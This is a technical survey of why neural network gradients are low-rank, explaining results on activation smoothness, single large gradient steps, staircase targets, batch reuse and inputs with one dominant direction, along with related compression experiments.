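
The formula approximates the outputs as zero and the slope as constant. Xu and colleagues bound the combined error by a quantity r(ε) that shrinks in proportion to ε when W₁ starts as ε times a matrix with orthonormal columns and the inputs are whitened. The first K singular values of G₁ lie within r(ε) of the values the formula gives, and the rest are at most r(ε). Halving the starting weights therefore roughly halves the remaining singular values and leaves the first K about the same.

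With ReLU, the tail doesn't shrink in this way. The slope of ReLU is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Shrinking an input toward zero doesn't change its sign, so the same units are on at ε = 0.001 as at ε = 0.1.

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output shows the difference. The inputs are e₁ and e₂, both with target 1, and both output weights are 1. The rows of W₁ are (1, −1) and (1, 1), each multiplied by ε/√2. The formula gives a multiple of the matrix whose four entries are all 1, which has rank one. With ReLU, the first unit is off for the second input, which sets one of the four entries to zero. The resulting matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), has rank two. The table gives the second singular value of the exact gradient as a share of the first, for ReLU and for SiLU, the smooth function x/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

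| Starting scale ε | SiLU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.394 |
| 0.01 | 0.0035 | 0.383 |
| 0.001 | 0.00035 | 0.382 |

A rough calculation gives the size of the ReLU tail in larger networks. With random starting weights, each entry of the on-off pattern is 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the pattern equals ½ everywhere plus a random pattern of +½ and −½. The constant part gives ½W₂ᵀE, which has rank at most K. The random part gives a term of the same squared size, because its entries have the same magnitude, but its random signs spread that term over all the available directions. If the inputs are orthonormal, multiplying by Xᵀ changes no singular value, so about half of the gradient's squared size lies in K directions and the other half is spread over all the available directions.

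By this count, each of the K directions is about √(d/K) times as strong as a typical remaining direction. For d = 1,000 and K = 5 the factor is about 14, which fits the ReLU example of Yaras and colleagues, where five singular values were clearly larger than the rest. For d = 64 and K = 4 it is only 4. Xu and colleagues calculated all the singular values in a network of that size at ε = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. With GELU, a smooth function similar to SiLU, the 60 smallest were proportional to ε. With ReLU they didn't change with ε, and Xu and colleagues describe them as similar in order of magnitude to the top four. So a ReLU gradient can have a clear low-rank part, particularly when d is much larger than K, but smaller starting weights won't make that part more dominant.

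Xu and colleagues also proved a version of this for ReLU. It applies when there are as many training examples as input dimensions, the inputs are orthonormal and the starting weights are Gaussian. If the hidden layer's width m is larger than a multiple of d log d, then with high probability at least d − K singular values stay above a lower bound that does not shrink with ε.

Smoothness is a matter of degree here, and depends on how much the activation's slope varies over the hidden units' inputs. Leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.5 is not smooth, but by the same rough count, only a tenth of the squared size is in the scattered part. SiLU(100x)/100 is smooth but looks almost exactly like ReLU. Its slope changes a hundred times faster near zero than SiLU's, so the starting weights have to be a hundred times smaller for the formula to be equally accurate.

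### Smooth functions with zero slope at the origin

The formula also fails for a smooth activation with φ′(0) = 0. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks*, list tanh and SiLU among the functions whose slope at zero is not zero, and x·tanh(x) as one whose slope vanishes there. Near zero, x·tanh(x) behaves like x² and has slope 2x. For a network with one output, the row of the first gradient that belongs to unit i becomes approximately

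−2aᵢwᵢᵀS, where S = Σₙ yₙxₙxₙᵀ.

Here aᵢ is the unit's output weight and wᵢ its vector of input weights. Each unit's gradient now depends on its own starting weights, so the full gradient can have rank up to d even with a single output. The full gradient is also of order ε, so it no longer has a large low-rank part that dominates the rest.

The units still tend to line up after many steps. With output weights held fixed, each step multiplies wᵢ by I + 2ηaᵢS, which turns units with a positive output weight towards the direction where S is most positive and the others towards the direction where it is most negative. A unit can point either way along its direction, so the units can end up along two pairs of opposite directions. With tanh, all the units move along the single vector YXᵀ or its opposite, which gives one pair. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang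 and Zhou, 2025) shows these patterns in networks of 100 units that learn sin(x) from very small starting weights: one pair for tanh and two for x·tanh(x). Those networks were trained with Adam, so the calculation for gradient descent is only a likely explanation.

A ReLU network can also reach low-rank weights over many gradient steps without a low-rank first gradient. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2023), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, studied binary classification. In their proof, the hidden units first turn towards one class or the other, and each group then fits only its own class. The on-off pattern is then constant within large blocks, so it no longer scatters the gradient over many directions. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, found a weaker preference for low rank in deeper ReLU networks.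 In the best direction for leaving the neighbourhood of zero weights, the top singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^¼ times as large as the others, a bound that reaches 2 only at the sixteenth layer.

### The theorem for later steps

A low-rank first gradient doesn't guarantee that later gradients use the same directions. Xu and colleagues address this with a theorem that has the following conditions:

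- The inputs are whitened (XXᵀ = I), and K is less than d/2.
- The hidden layer has at least d units, φ(0) = 0, and both the slope of φ and its rate of change are bounded.
- W₂ has rank K and stays fixed while full-batch gradient descent trains W₁ on squared error.
- W₁ starts as ε times a matrix with orthonormal columns, with ε small enough that r(ε) is less than half of φ′(0) times the K-th singular value of W₂ᵀYXᵀ.
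- The learning rate is small, and no entry of the residual grows without limit.

The d − 2K idle directions come from the same two groups of conditions as in the linear case, except that the K leading directions of the first gradient replace those of the target. One backward pass at the start of training is enough to find the idle directions.

In coordinates built from them, W₁ splits into four blocks. When m = d, the active block has 2K rows and 2K columns. The other three start at zero or, for the idle directions themselves, at ε times the identity. In a linear network with an orthogonal start, the two off-diagonal blocks remain exactly zero. Here all three can change, but the theorem limits how far. If Δ is the change in one of them during a step, and p = d − 2K, then

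‖Δ‖/√p ≤ η √(σ₁²A²/p + σ²_{K+1}),

where ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The σ's are the singular values of the current gradient. The number A measures how far its K leading directions have turned since the start, and is zero if they haven't turned at all.

The two terms bound the two contributions a gradient can make along an idle direction. The first comes from its top K singular directions, which can rotate toward the idle direction and contribute at most σ₁A. The second comes from the rest of the gradient, which can point anywhere but contributes at most σ_{K+1}, its largest singular value.

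At the first step A is zero, and the bound reduces to the tail of the first gradient, which is of order ε. Later the leading directions turn, but the gradient also shrinks as the network fits the data. Xu and colleagues combine these two effects in a corollary, which shows that after the first step the bound is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is a factor that decays from 1 towards 0 during training. The bound is small early on, when the directions have barely turned. It peaks in mid-training, at s = ½, when the directions have turned and the gradient is still sizeable, and it is small again at the end, when the gradient is small.

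The corollary is less certain than the theorem because it assumes that the gradient decays geometrically, that its leading singular values decay at a similar rate and that its tail stays small. Xu and colleagues checked these assumptions in experiments but did not prove them. The printed result also omits the σ_{K+1} term that appears in the last line of the proof, so the rise and fall applies only to the part of the bound that comes from turning.

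Even with the corollary, the bound applies only to single steps. If s falls as e^(−cηt), summing ηs(1 − s) over training gives about 1/(2c), which depends on neither the learning rate nor ε. The bound therefore allows the idle blocks to change by an amount that doesn't vanish as the starting weights shrink. The evidence that they barely change comes from experiments.

The conditions also exclude the common case of one-hot labels and centred inputs, because the K-th singular value of W₂ᵀYXᵀ is then zero and no ε is small enough. The argument should still work with K − 1 in place of K, since it relies only on a gap between the strong directions and the rest.

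### Tests on synthetic data

Xu and colleagues first compared six activation functions in four-layer networks of width 32. They drew 2,000 examples from overlapping Gaussian clusters, with d = 32 dimensions and K = 4 classes, and then whitened the data. The smooth functions were GELU, SiLU and ELU, which equals x for positive numbers and eˣ − 1 for negative ones. The others were ReLU, leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01, and a leaky ReLU with a random slope. In the smooth networks, the middle 24 singular directions of each hidden weight matrix turned much more slowly than in the non-smooth ones, and their singular values stayed closer to their initial values.

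Whitening made the inputs in this comparison small, although the starting weights were not (ε was 1). When 2,000 examples satisfy XXᵀ = I, a typical entry of X is about 0.022, and multiplying by an orthogonal W₁ leaves the typical size unchanged. A smooth activation is almost linear over such a narrow range, whereas ReLU is just as nonlinear as over a wide one. The comparison therefore illustrates the mechanism well, but it is an easy test for the smooth activations.

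In the exact setting of the theorem, with d = 64, 72 hidden units, K = 4 and ε = 0.01, the active block accounted for nearly all the squared change in W₁ for all three smooth functions. The block is 16 by 8, so it holds 128 of the matrix's 4,608 entries. The results were almost the same when Xu and colleagues also trained W₂, so holding the output weights fixed appears to be a convenience for the proof. They found the same concentration in the three hidden matrices of four-layer ELU and GELU networks, using the initial weights to carry the idle directions from one layer to the next.

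A further experiment used unwhitened inputs, cross-entropy loss and batches of 32. This was a harder test because the inputs were no longer tiny. The active block still accounted for most of the change with SGD and momentum. Its share was lower with Adam and with Muon, an optimiser that makes the singular values of each step roughly equal. The lower share is expected because Adam rescales entries separately and Muon strengthens directions that the theorem needs to be weak.

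### Networks of width 20

If nearly all the change happens in small blocks, a network that contains only those blocks might learn equally well. Xu and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing with 784 pixels and ten classes. The full network had four layers and a width of 784. The small one had a width of 20, or 2K, where K is the number of classes. In it, a 784-by-20 matrix reduces each image to 20 numbers, three 20-by-20 matrices replace the hidden layers, and another 784-by-20 matrix expands the result before the output layer.

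In a linear network, this kind of compression reproduces the large network almost exactly. With an activation function it may not, because applying φ to 20 mixtures of pixels is different from applying it to 784 hidden units and then mixing the results. Still, with both GELU and SiLU, the small network's test loss and accuracy stayed close to the full network's throughout 1,500 passes over the data. This close match required starting the two outer matrices in the active directions found from the first gradient, after which they were trained with the rest of the network.

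For a three-layer version, Xu and colleagues count 40,000 parameters, down from 1.2 million. The same count for the four-layer networks gives 40,400, down from 1.85 million. Nearly all of the remaining parameters are in the two outer matrices and the output layer, and the 20-by-20 matrices contribute only 1,200.

Finding the directions also takes little computation. The lottery-ticket method, a rival approach, has to train the full network for a while to find a sparse subnetwork that trains as well as the whole. Xu and colleagues calculate that their method takes fewer arithmetic operations to set up whenever that search takes 13 or more training steps.

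Small networks that started in random 20-dimensional subspaces got stuck at a much higher loss. To see how accurate the starting directions must be, Xu and colleagues tilted them away from the active subspace by a chosen angle in a network with SiLU activations. With tilts of up to 45 degrees, the network reached nearly the same accuracy. At 60 and 75 degrees it settled at progressively worse solutions, and at 90 degrees it never did better than guessing.

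These results suggest why small random subspaces fail. A random 20-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space captures on average 20/784, or 2.6%, of the squared length of any given vector. That corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees between the vector and the subspace, which falls between the angles of the two worst settings in the experiment. Random subspaces with many more dimensions capture more, and other researchers have trained networks in them successfully.

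### A larger image classifier

The second test used CIFAR-10 and VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by a three-layer perceptron. To save computation, Xu and colleagues shrank the input to the perceptron, which cut the model from 138 million parameters to about 50 million. They also replaced the ReLUs with GELU or SiLU. The convolutional layers started from weights trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. They compressed only the perceptron, to width 20, using directions estimated from a single batch of 128 images.

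When all layers trained together, the compressed model reached almost the same test accuracy as the full one but took noticeably more epochs. Xu and colleagues attribute the delay to the rough estimate of the directions. With random directions, the compressed model never did better than chance.

With the convolutional layers frozen and only the perceptron trained, the compressed version ended about 5–10% below the full one in test accuracy. This is probably because trainable convolutional layers can adapt their features to fit through 20 directions, whereas frozen ones can't. Doubling the width to 40 closed much of the gap, especially with SiLU. Further doublings, up to 160, helped less and less, and a gap of about 2–3% remained. So 2K directions were too few for fixed features, though a small multiple of K came close.

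## One large gradient step in a network with a single output

The formula for the classifier's first gradient relied on small starting weights, which kept the activation's slope nearly constant. With weights of ordinary size, the slope differs between units and between examples. But if there are many random inputs, most of this variation averages out, and the first gradient of a network with one output is again close to rank one. This makes it possible to calculate what one step can learn, and how much data or how many more steps it takes to learn the rest.

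The usual setting has n training examples whose d input coordinates are independent standard normal numbers. The target depends on only r hidden directions u₁ to u_r, with r much smaller than d:

y = g(u₁ᵀx, …, u_rᵀx).

Given these directions, a network would have to learn a function of r variables instead of d. The inputs vary equally in every direction, so the network can learn these directions only from the labels.

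### Why every unit moves along the same direction

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, study the network

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ aᵢφ(wᵢᵀx),

with m hidden units. The weight vectors wᵢ, which are the rows of W, start with random entries of variance 1/d, so each wᵢᵀx is roughly a standard normal number. The output weights aᵢ are random too, with a typical size of 1/√m. The outputs therefore start close to zero, and the residual is close to −y. Leaving out the constant 1/√m, the gradient for unit i is

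gᵢ ≈ −aᵢ · (1/n) Σₖ yₖ φ′(wᵢᵀxₖ) xₖ.

Now split the slope into its mean and a remainder, φ′(z) = μ + ρ(z), where μ is the average of φ′(z) over standard normal z. For ReLU, this is the earlier split of the on-off pattern into a constant ½ and a random ±½. The mean contributes

−μaᵢβ̂, where β̂ = (1/n) Σₖ yₖxₖ.

The vector β̂ is the same for every unit. This part of the gradient moves all the units along one line in input space, and each unit's output weight sets how far it moves and which way. For the whole layer,

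G ≈ −μaβ̂ᵀ − R, with R = (1/n)[(ay) ⊙ ρ(WX)]Xᵀ,

where y is the row of labels. The first term has rank one. It is the formula from the two-layer classifier with the average slope μ in place of φ′(0), since YXᵀ equals nβ̂ᵀ when there is one output.

As in the ReLU classifier, the remainder R has no pattern, so it spreads over many directions even though it is not small in total. A 10,000-by-10,000 matrix of ones has a largest singular value of 10,000, while a matrix of random signs of the same size has a largest singular value of only about 200. The matrix ρ(WX) behaves much like the random-sign matrix, and multiplying its rows by output weights and its columns by labels adds only slowly growing factors to its largest singular value. Ba and colleagues prove that, when n, d and m grow in proportion, the largest singular value of G minus the rank-one term is at most a constant times (log n)²/√n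 times the largest singular value of G.

This result concerns the largest singular value, and the share of squared size can look quite different. A rough count for ReLU and a linear target of unit strength puts the rank-one term's share at

(1 + d/n)/(1 + 2d/n).

This share is 92% with ten examples per input dimension, but only two thirds with one example per dimension. With one example per dimension, the stable rank is about 1.5, while the nuclear rank of a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand units would be above a hundred. The gradient has one dominant direction and a long tail, like the earlier matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1.

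The argument also needs μ to be non-zero. For an even activation such as x², the slopes at z and −z cancel, so μ is zero and the rank-one term disappears.

### What the common direction contains

With unlimited data, β̂ becomes the average of yx, which for these inputs is the coefficient vector of the best linear fit to the target. For y = x₁ + x₁x₂, this vector is e₁, because the product x₁x₂ contributes nothing, as in the earlier example with four inputs. With finite data, β̂ also contains noise of length about √(d/n) times the typical size of y, so n has to be at least comparable to d to keep the noise from being much larger than the signal.

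A rank-one gradient reduces a search over d dimensions to one direction, but that direction mixes the coordinates the target depends on. If y = x₁ + x₂ + x₁² − x₂², the first step finds e₁ + e₂ and can't separate the two coordinates. If the target has no linear part, as with x₁x₂ or x₁² − 1, β̂ is noise but the gradient is still close to rank one, so low rank alone doesn't show that the step has found a relevant direction.

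### How the step size decides what the network can fit

Ba and colleagues multiply the learning rate η by √m to offset the 1/√m in the network, so one step adds approximately ημaβ̂ᵀ to the starting weights. The random starting matrix has singular values of up to about 1 + √(m/d), and a weak rank-one addition disappears among them. It produces a spike, meaning a singular value clearly separated from the rest, only if its strength

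θ = ημ √(b² + (d/n)‖y‖²)

exceeds (m/d)^¼. Here b is the strength of the target's linear part and ‖y‖² its mean square without label noise.

For a linear target of strength 1, with as many units as inputs and four examples per input dimension, the starting singular values fill the range from 0 to 2, and the threshold is θ = 1. At θ = 2, by the theorem, the spike is at 2.5, and the squared cosine between its input direction and the target's is 0.6. Below θ = 1, the top singular vector has no measurable alignment with the target, even though the gradient is almost rank one.

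A visible spike doesn't mean that the network can fit anything new. To test this, Ba and colleagues freeze the first layer after the step and fit the output weights to fresh data by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. They compare the result with random features, where the first layer keeps its random weights, and with kernel methods, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. When n is proportional to d, random features and a broad class of kernels can learn only the linear part of the target, so their squared error is at least the size of the non-linear part.

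If η stays constant as the network grows, one step improves on random features but still can't beat the best linear model, because the step changes a unit's input by only about ημaᵢβ̂ᵀx, which is of order 1/√m. Over such a small range any smooth activation is nearly a straight line, so the unit gains only a term linear in β̂ᵀx. For odd activations, Ba and colleagues prove that the network still can't beat the best linear model after any fixed number of such steps, but the proof doesn't cover training that lengthens as the network grows. In one of their ReLU simulations with η = 0.1, the network began to learn the non-linear part after about 30 steps.

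If η grows in proportion to √m, the change in a unit's input is comparable to the input itself. The activation is noticeably nonlinear over a change of this size, so the hidden units can represent curved functions of β̂ᵀx. Ba and colleagues study a target that depends on a single direction, y = g(s) with s = uᵀx. After the step, a unit receives roughly κs + ξ, where κ depends on its output weight and ξ is noise from its random start. Suppose the activation and g are both erf, an S-shaped function similar to tanh. Averaging erf(κs + ξ) over the noise gives erf(κs/√3), which equals the target when κ = √3. Because the output weights vary, some units receive about the right κ at any step size of this order, and the regression can use them to fit the target. Ba and colleagues show that the error then falls in proportion to d/n, well below the error the kernels can reach.

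Some pairs give weaker results. With tanh for both functions, one large step beats the kernel limit if n/d is large enough, but Ba and colleagues don't prove that the error vanishes. With softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, the best match of this kind leaves an error of about 0.03, and in simulations with 1,024 inputs the error levelled off above zero. Ba and colleagues expect most targets, even those that depend on a single direction, to need more than one step.

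The change between the two step sizes is gradual. Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* that a learning rate that grows with the sample size adds several spikes to the matrix of hidden outputs, each for a different polynomial. The spike for the quadratic term appears when η passes order m^¼, the spike for the cubic term when η passes order m^⅓, and so on towards √m. All these polynomials are functions of the same variable, β̂ᵀx, so one new direction in the weights can produce several new directions in the activations.

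### Finding several directions in one step

The other hidden directions are present in the first gradient, in the remainder R, but they are weak. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, bring them out by first fitting a constant and a linear function to the labels and subtracting both. This removes the rank-one term. For a ReLU unit with starting weights wⱼ, the gradient of their loss with unlimited data is then

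gⱼ ≈ −(2/√(2π)) aⱼHwⱼ,

where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the target.

For y = x₁x₂, the only non-zero entries of H are two ones, and multiplying by H swaps the first two coordinates and sets the rest to zero. A unit with starting weights (w₁, w₂, w₃, …) therefore moves along (w₂, w₁, 0, …). Because the starting weights are random, the units move along different combinations of e₁ and e₂, and together their gradients span both directions. In general H has rank at most r, so subtracting the linear part replaces a gradient of rank one with one whose main part has rank up to r.

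The price is more data. A random unit vector has a component of only about 1/√d along any fixed direction, so Hwⱼ is about 1/√d in length. The sampling noise is about √(d/n), just as for β̂. The signal exceeds the noise only when n is larger than d². In full, Damian and colleagues prove that about

d²r + drᵖ

examples are enough to learn a polynomial of degree p, ignoring constants and logarithms, if H has rank r and is well conditioned. Kernel methods in the same setting need about dᵖ. For d = 1,000, r = 2 and p = 5, that is about two million examples against 10¹⁵. The first term pays for finding the directions, and the second for fitting the function once they are known.

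Their experiment was much smaller than these figures, with ten inputs. The target was the sum of a quadratic and a fourth-degree polynomial of one coordinate, each contributing half of the variance. The network trained by their method reached almost zero excess error with only 100 hidden units, while random features and a linearised version of the network learned only the quadratic half. The gradient-trained network could find the direction from the quadratic part alone, and could then fit the fourth-degree part as an ordinary one-dimensional curve.

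If the target has no quadratic part, H no longer reveals the direction. In *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) extend the sample-size estimate to such targets. They write the target in Hermite polynomials, which for one variable begin z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z and are uncorrelated with each other under a normal distribution. The leap index ℓ is the lowest degree that appears, not counting the constant. A term of degree ℓ contributes a signal of about d^(−(ℓ−1)/2) to the first gradient, which matches the noise of √(d/n) when n ≈ d^ℓ. They prove that with noticeably fewer than d^ℓ examples, only a vanishing fraction of each unit's weights lies in the target's subspace after one step. They also prove that with d^ℓ examples and a suitably large step, the units span all the directions in the degree-ℓ part.

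The exponent depends on the leap index, not on the number of directions. Learning two directions or ten takes about d² examples, up to factors that don't depend on d, if all the directions appear in the quadratic part and none appear in the linear part.

A linear part in the target makes the other parts harder to detect, because its signal is of order one, about √d times stronger than that of the quadratic part, and extra data doesn't change that ratio. A single large step on such a target therefore learns one direction, however many examples it uses. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues tested this with 512 inputs and a target that applied the same function to each of two hidden directions and added the results. With the original labels, the error settled at the level expected from learning one direction. When they first subtracted an estimate of the linear part, the error fell further once n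 reached about d², to below that of a quadratic kernel.

### Directions that open up after the first step

More steps can do the same work with far less data. Take y = x₁ + x₁x₂ again. After the first step, unit i has a sizeable weight cᵢ on x₁, so its slope φ′ now varies with x₁. The component of its next gradient along e₂ is proportional to the average of

x₁x₂ · φ′(cᵢx₁ + ξ) · x₂,

where ξ is the contribution of the unit's other weights. Averaging over x₂ leaves x₁φ′(cᵢx₁ + ξ), whose average is generally not zero because the slope and x₁ are now correlated. Before the first step, cᵢ was close to zero and so was this average. The second step therefore finds e₂ from a batch of order d, where a single step would have needed at least d².

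Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues prove a general rule for polynomial targets and activations, with a new batch of order d at every step. If the directions found so far are held at fixed values, the next step finds any new direction in which the target then has a linear part. Researchers call a target a staircase if repeating this rule reaches all its directions. Writing He₃(z) for z³ − 3z, the rule gives:

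| Target | Found in step 1 | Found in step 2 | Found in step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ | e₁ | e₂ | – |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + He₃(x₁)x₃ | e₁ | e₂ and e₃ | – |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + He₃(x₂)x₃ | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₁² − x₂² | e₁ + e₂ | e₁ − e₂ | – |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₁² + x₂² | e₁ + e₂ | nothing | nothing |
| x₁ + x₂x₃ | e₁ | nothing | nothing |

The fourth and fifth targets differ by one sign. With v = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and u = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, the fourth is √2v + 2uv, which is linear in u for fixed v. The fifth is √2v + v² + u², which depends on u only through u². With the second target, a later gradient can have more than one strong direction, because e₂ and e₃ appear together in proportions that differ between units.

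The rule applies to a fixed number of steps as d grows, so longer training may still find the missing directions. For a target with one hidden direction and leap index 2, earlier work shows that SGD on one example at a time finds the direction after about d log d examples. For a higher leap index ℓ, it takes about d^(ℓ−1) examples. One giant step needs more, d^ℓ, but a cluster of machines can compute its average gradient in parallel.

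A wide network can also fit some functions of directions its weights haven't learned. With a fixed number of units, a network that has found only e₁ can't predict x₁x₂ from x₁ alone, so its squared error on the target x₁ + x₁x₂ is at least 1 out of a total variance of 2. If the number of units is proportional to d, the untrained parts of the weights act as random features. These can fit functions that are linear in the other coordinates, with coefficients that may depend on x₁, and x₁x₂ is such a function. In simulations with 256 inputs, taking one step and then refitting the output weights reduced the error on x₁ + x₁x₂ far below that of random features. It gave no such advantage on x₁ + x₂x₃, because x₂x₃ isn't linear in the unlearned coordinates.

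### Seeing the same examples twice

The staircase results assume new examples at every step, but most training reuses the same data. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues found in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) that reusing data changes which targets a network can learn. They trained a single ReLU unit on He₃ of one hidden direction, using 5,000-dimensional inputs and 15,000 examples. The unit learned nothing with a new batch at each step, but when they reused the same batch, its weights correlated with the hidden direction after two steps.

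After the first step, the weights depend on each label in the batch. On example k from the same batch, β̂ᵀxₖ contains the term yₖ‖xₖ‖²/n, which is about (d/n)yₖ. The slope of the unit at the second step therefore depends on yₖ, and the gradient weights each input by yₖ times a function of yₖ. Expanding this product in powers of yₖ gives terms in yₖ²xₖ, yₖ³xₖ and so on, as if the network were also fitting the squares and cubes of the labels. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) describes reusing a batch as equivalent to transforming the labels.

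For y = He₃(z), the average of yz is zero, so the first step finds no linear signal. The average of y²z is also zero, but the average of y³z is 324. Cubing the labels creates a linear part that the original target lacks. This doesn't happen on a new batch, because β̂ᵀx doesn't contain the label there.

Transforming the labels doesn't help when the target is even. If y is the same for z and −z, so is every function of y, and its correlation with z is still zero. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues prove that a network can't find such a direction in any fixed number of steps on a batch of order d, and their simulations with the fourth Hermite polynomial are consistent with this. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) states the condition for their positive result as a generative exponent of one, where the generative exponent is the leap index after the most helpful transformation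 of the labels.

Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, work out what two steps do to the spectrum when the width is proportional to d. With learning rates of order m^α₁ and m^α₂, both exponents below ½, the second gradient is a sum of rank-one terms. The k-th new term adds a matrix of size about

m^(α₂ − k(½ − α₁))

to the weights. It matters only if that exponent is at least zero, so the number of new terms is α₂/(½ − α₁), rounded down, up to a limit set by the degree of the activation. If α₁ + α₂ is less than ½, there are none. Two steps on the same batch then have the same effect as one step with the combined learning rate, and the change to the weights stays close to rank one.

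Their simulation used α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.4, which allows two new terms. The first has a coefficient of zero because the activation, tanh, is an odd function, so one new spike should join the old one. They found this with 14,000 inputs, 20,000 units and 40,000 examples of the He₃ target. When they reused the batch, the second singular vector of the weights aligned with the hidden direction. The strongest was still β̂, which for this target is noise that carries no information about new inputs, although it holds the traces of the labels that the second step needs. Keeping only the strongest direction would have discarded everything the network had learned about the target.

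Moniri and Hassani assume that the target is a sum of functions, each of a single direction, and that these directions are perpendicular. They prove that two steps, each on a new batch, never find a direction whose function has no linear part. This agrees with the staircase rule, because fixing the input's values along the other directions only adds a constant to that function, which can't create a missing linear part.

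Even targets need more steps, though not necessarily more data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, prove that slightly more than order d examples are enough for a broad class of polynomial targets with several directions, even ones. They use an activation whose slope is zero at the origin, so each step roughly multiplies a unit's weights by a matrix of the form

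(1/n) Σₖ ℓₖxₖxₖᵀ,

where ℓₖ is the derivative of the loss on example k when the output is zero. For squared error ℓₖ is −yₖ, which gives the matrix S from the x·tanh(x) example, apart from sign and scale. Its large eigenvalues belong to the hidden directions and its smaller ones to noise.

The number of steps must be neither too small nor too large. Suppose that d = 10,000, that two hidden directions have eigenvalues 1 and 0.8, and that the noise has eigenvalues of at most 0.4. A unit starts with about 0.01 of its length along each hidden direction and nearly all the rest in the noise. After ten multiplications, the weaker hidden direction is about ten times as strong as the noise and a ninth as strong as the other hidden direction. After 30, it is 800 times weaker than the other, and the learned weights effectively have only one dimension. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop training the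 first layer at an intermediate time. That time has to grow with d, because the hidden directions start about √d times weaker than the noise.

Nearly all of these proofs assume that the output weights stay fixed while the first layer trains, or change much more slowly. They also assume that inputs vary equally in every direction, as *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) points out for the rank-one results. Findings for inputs with one dominant direction conflict.

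## Input data with one dominant direction

Real inputs rarely vary equally in every direction. In photographs, for example, neighbouring pixels tend to brighten and darken together, so overall brightness varies far more than fine detail. The gradient is a sum of outer products with the inputs, so a direction that is strong in the data can be strong in the gradient too, even if it doesn't help predict the labels.

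In *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar model such data as a background plus one strong direction. Each input is

x = b + n^ν z q,

where n is the number of training examples, q is a fixed vector of length one, and z is a standard normal number that differs between examples. The background b is Gaussian, with variances 1, 2^(−α), 3^(−α) and so on along its own directions. A larger α makes the background decay faster, and a larger ν makes q stronger. Most of their simulations used 750 examples with 1,000 input dimensions, which gives the following strengths when α = 0:

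| ν | Standard deviation along q | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 2.3 | 0.5% |
| 3/8 | 12 | 13% |
| 3/4 | 143 | 95% |

The network is f(x) = γ Σᵢ aᵢφ(wᵢᵀx), with m hidden units, weight vectors wᵢ of length one, fixed output weights aᵢ of +1 or −1, and a scaling constant γ.

### Splitting the gradient into four parts

In the evenly spread case, splitting the activation's slope into its mean μ and a remainder ρ gave one rank-one term and a scattered rest. Here the inputs split as well, into a background matrix B and the strong part n^ν q zᵀ. Multiplying out gives four products:

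| | Background | Strong direction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean slope | S₁, rank one | S₁₂, rank one |
| Remainder of the slope | E, many directions | S₂, rank one |

With r for the vector of residuals, the three rank-one parts are

- S₁ = (γ/n) (a ⊙ μ)(Br)ᵀ
- S₁₂ = (γ/n) n^ν (zᵀr) (a ⊙ μ)qᵀ
- S₂ = (γ/n) n^ν (a ⊙ [ρ(WX)(r ⊙ z)]) qᵀ

The residual part, S₁, moves every unit along Br, the sum of the background inputs weighted by the errors. Through this part, the network learns what can be predicted linearly from the background. The linking term, S₁₂, moves the units in the same proportions as S₁, but along q. Its size depends on zᵀr, so it is large only if the strong coordinate is correlated with the errors. The sum of the three parts has rank at most two because S₁₂ shares one factor with S₁ and the other with S₂.

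The strong-direction part, S₂, moves each unit along q by a different amount. For a smooth activation and random starting weights, a rough calculation makes the amount for unit i proportional to

aᵢ (wᵢᵀq) n^(2ν) × (average of rz²) × (average of φ″).

If every label is positive and the first outputs are small, the residuals have a negative average, and so does rz². S₂ can therefore be large even when q is unrelated to the labels. S₂ can also contain information about the labels, for example when the label depends on z². Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that the residual part fits the network to its task and the strong-direction part adapts it to the inputs. This summary is fair if "adapts" doesn't imply that the network improves.

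### The thresholds at ¼ and ½

For random weights, wᵢᵀq is about 1/√d, and d is proportional to n in the theory, so the amount above grows as n^(2ν−½). On the same scale, S₁ stays constant when α = 0, so S₂ can match it in size at ν = ¼. At ν = ½, the strong direction contributes as much to a typical unit's input as the whole background. The slope then varies substantially with z, and S₂ can reach a size of order n^ν.

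| ν | Leading part of the gradient | Approximate rank |
|---|---|---|
| Below ¼ | S₁ + S₁₂ | One |
| ¼ to ½ | S₁ + S₁₂ + S₂ | Up to two |
| ½ and above | S₁₂ + S₂, along q | One |

When ν is below ¼, the leading part equals (γ/n)(a ⊙ μ)(Xr)ᵀ, the same formula as for evenly spread inputs, but this leading part can still point mostly along q. If z and r have a fixed correlation, S₁₂ is about n^ν times as large as S₁, so it dominates at any positive ν once n is large. If z and r are unrelated, S₁₂ stays smaller than S₁ until ν reaches ½. Across six activation functions and three losses, Sonthalia and colleagues most often measured a correlation close to that of unrelated vectors.

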